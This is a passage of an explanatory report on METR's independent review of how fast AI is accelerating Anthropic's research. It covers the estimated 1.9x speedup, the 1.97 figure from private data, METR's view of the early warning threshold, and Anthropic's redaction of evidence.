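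METR mainly examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not whether an earlier forecast had come true. It estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but was very unsure of this. Dividing an improvement among its causes is hard even with internal records.

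Access to the private figures changed how one public claim looked. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

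Outsiders can't repeat most of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still disclose this and describe the important redactions. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would probably not have settled the matter.
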